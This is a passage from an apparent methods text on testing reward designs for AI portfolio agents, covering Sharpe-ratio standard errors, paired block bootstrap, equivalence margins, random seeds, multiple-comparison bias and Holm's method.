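Stage 5 repeats the comparison on new market data, where chance becomes the main difficulty. If daily returns are independent and normally distributed, a daily Sharpe ratio S measured over n days has a standard error of about

√((1 + S²/2)/n).

Annualising multiplies this by √252. Because daily ratios are so small that S²/2 hardly matters, the standard error of the annualised ratio is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. With one year of data, the standard error is about 1, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 will have a negative measured ratio in roughly three years out of ten.

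Measuring returns every hour would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the mean return, and only more years of data can make that estimate more precise. Correlation between days also changes the standard error, which rises by about 11% if a tenth of each day's deviation carries over to the next.

Comparing two strategies over the same days removes the luck they share. If ρ is the correlation between their returns, the standard error of the difference between their annualised ratios is about

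√(2(1 − ρ)/years).

| Years of test data | Standard error of one ratio | Standard error of the difference, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Even for two such similar strategies, a difference of 0.2 takes 20 years of data to reach two standard errors.

A paired block bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the difference between two strategies' Sharpe ratios without assuming normal or independent returns. It draws blocks of, say, 20 consecutive days at random, with replacement, until it has a record of the original length. It draws blocks rather than single days to preserve calm and turbulent spells. It then calculates the difference in Sharpe ratios using the same days for both strategies, which preserves the market movements they share. The standard deviation of the differences over a thousand or more repetitions estimates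 the standard error. The estimate can't account for kinds of markets missing from the record.

*AI-Driven Portfolio Management* (Aarnio, 2025) applied a test of this type to three agents trained on data from 2010 to 2019 for ten large US stocks. In the test years, 2020 to 2024, an equally weighted portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.075, while the agents had ratios of 0.916, 0.840 and 0.805. The p-values for the differences were between 0.46 and 0.51, so gaps at least this large would appear about half the time even if the strategies' true Sharpe ratios were equal.

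Such a result doesn't prove that the strategies are equally good either. To support that claim, the designer has to choose a margin in advance, such as 0.2, and show that the plausible differences lie within it. Singh and colleagues do this with two one-sided tests. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin. With five years of data and a correlation of 0.9, that interval extends 0.33 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide for a margin of 0.2. The designer would need at least 13.5 years of data, even if the measured difference were zero.

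### Random seeds and market history

Each reward needs several training runs with different random seeds. For each seed, Singh and colleagues tested both methods in a comparison on the same problems and evaluation samples, then analysed the differences seed by seed. A portfolio study can do the same by using one starting network and one order of episodes per seed for both rewards.

Using more seeds reduces the uncertainty from training, but not from the test period. Suppose the difference between two rewards has a standard deviation of 0.3 across seeds, and the test period contributes a standard error of 0.2. The combined standard error is √(0.2² + 0.3²/5), or 0.24, with five seeds and 0.204 with 50. An error bar calculated only from the variation across those 50 seeds would be 0.04.

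Singh and colleagues encountered this problem with a much larger supply of test data. In three separate studies of one model, training on selected problems gave a small gain that was statistically significant across seeds. All three studies used the same 200 test problems, and when the researchers resampled both the seeds and the problems, the interval for the gain included zero in every study. They then tested the final agents on 1,543 other problems, where the gain was 0.8 points and the interval excluded zero. A portfolio researcher doesn't have that much unused market history. Testing on other countries' markets can help, but those markets often rise and fall together, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent markets would.

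### Choosing the best of many rewards

A designer who tries many rewards and reports the best one will overstate its performance, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. The table shows the average overstatement of the winner's annualised Sharpe ratio after five years of testing, if all the rewards produce equally good strategies:

| Rewards tried | Unrelated strategies | Return correlation of 0.9 |
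|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.32 |

The number of rewards tried has to include the ones the designer abandoned and never published. Different penalty weights, learning rates and network designs also count if the designer chose among them by their test results.

Choosing the reward on validation data avoids this bias, as long as the designer tests only the chosen reward, once, on a later period. If the designer changes the reward because of the test result, that period has become validation data, and the next unbiased test needs new data.

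A study that reports several comparisons can adjust the threshold for significance. If ten rewards perform the same as the standard one, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks better or worse at the 5% level is about 40%. Holm's method, which Singh and colleagues use, controls this chance. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons left. For four rewards with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, the first three thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167 and 0.025. The first two results are significant, but the third is not, so the method stops there, although 0.030 would have been significant as a single test.

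Singh and colleagues also wrote down their hypotheses, main comparisons and margins before each study. A similar plan for a portfolio reward should specify the definition of the Sharpe ratio, the trading costs, the test dates, the number of seeds and the rule for choosing checkpoints. Otherwise, a designer could try several reasonable versions of each and report the combination that favours the new reward.
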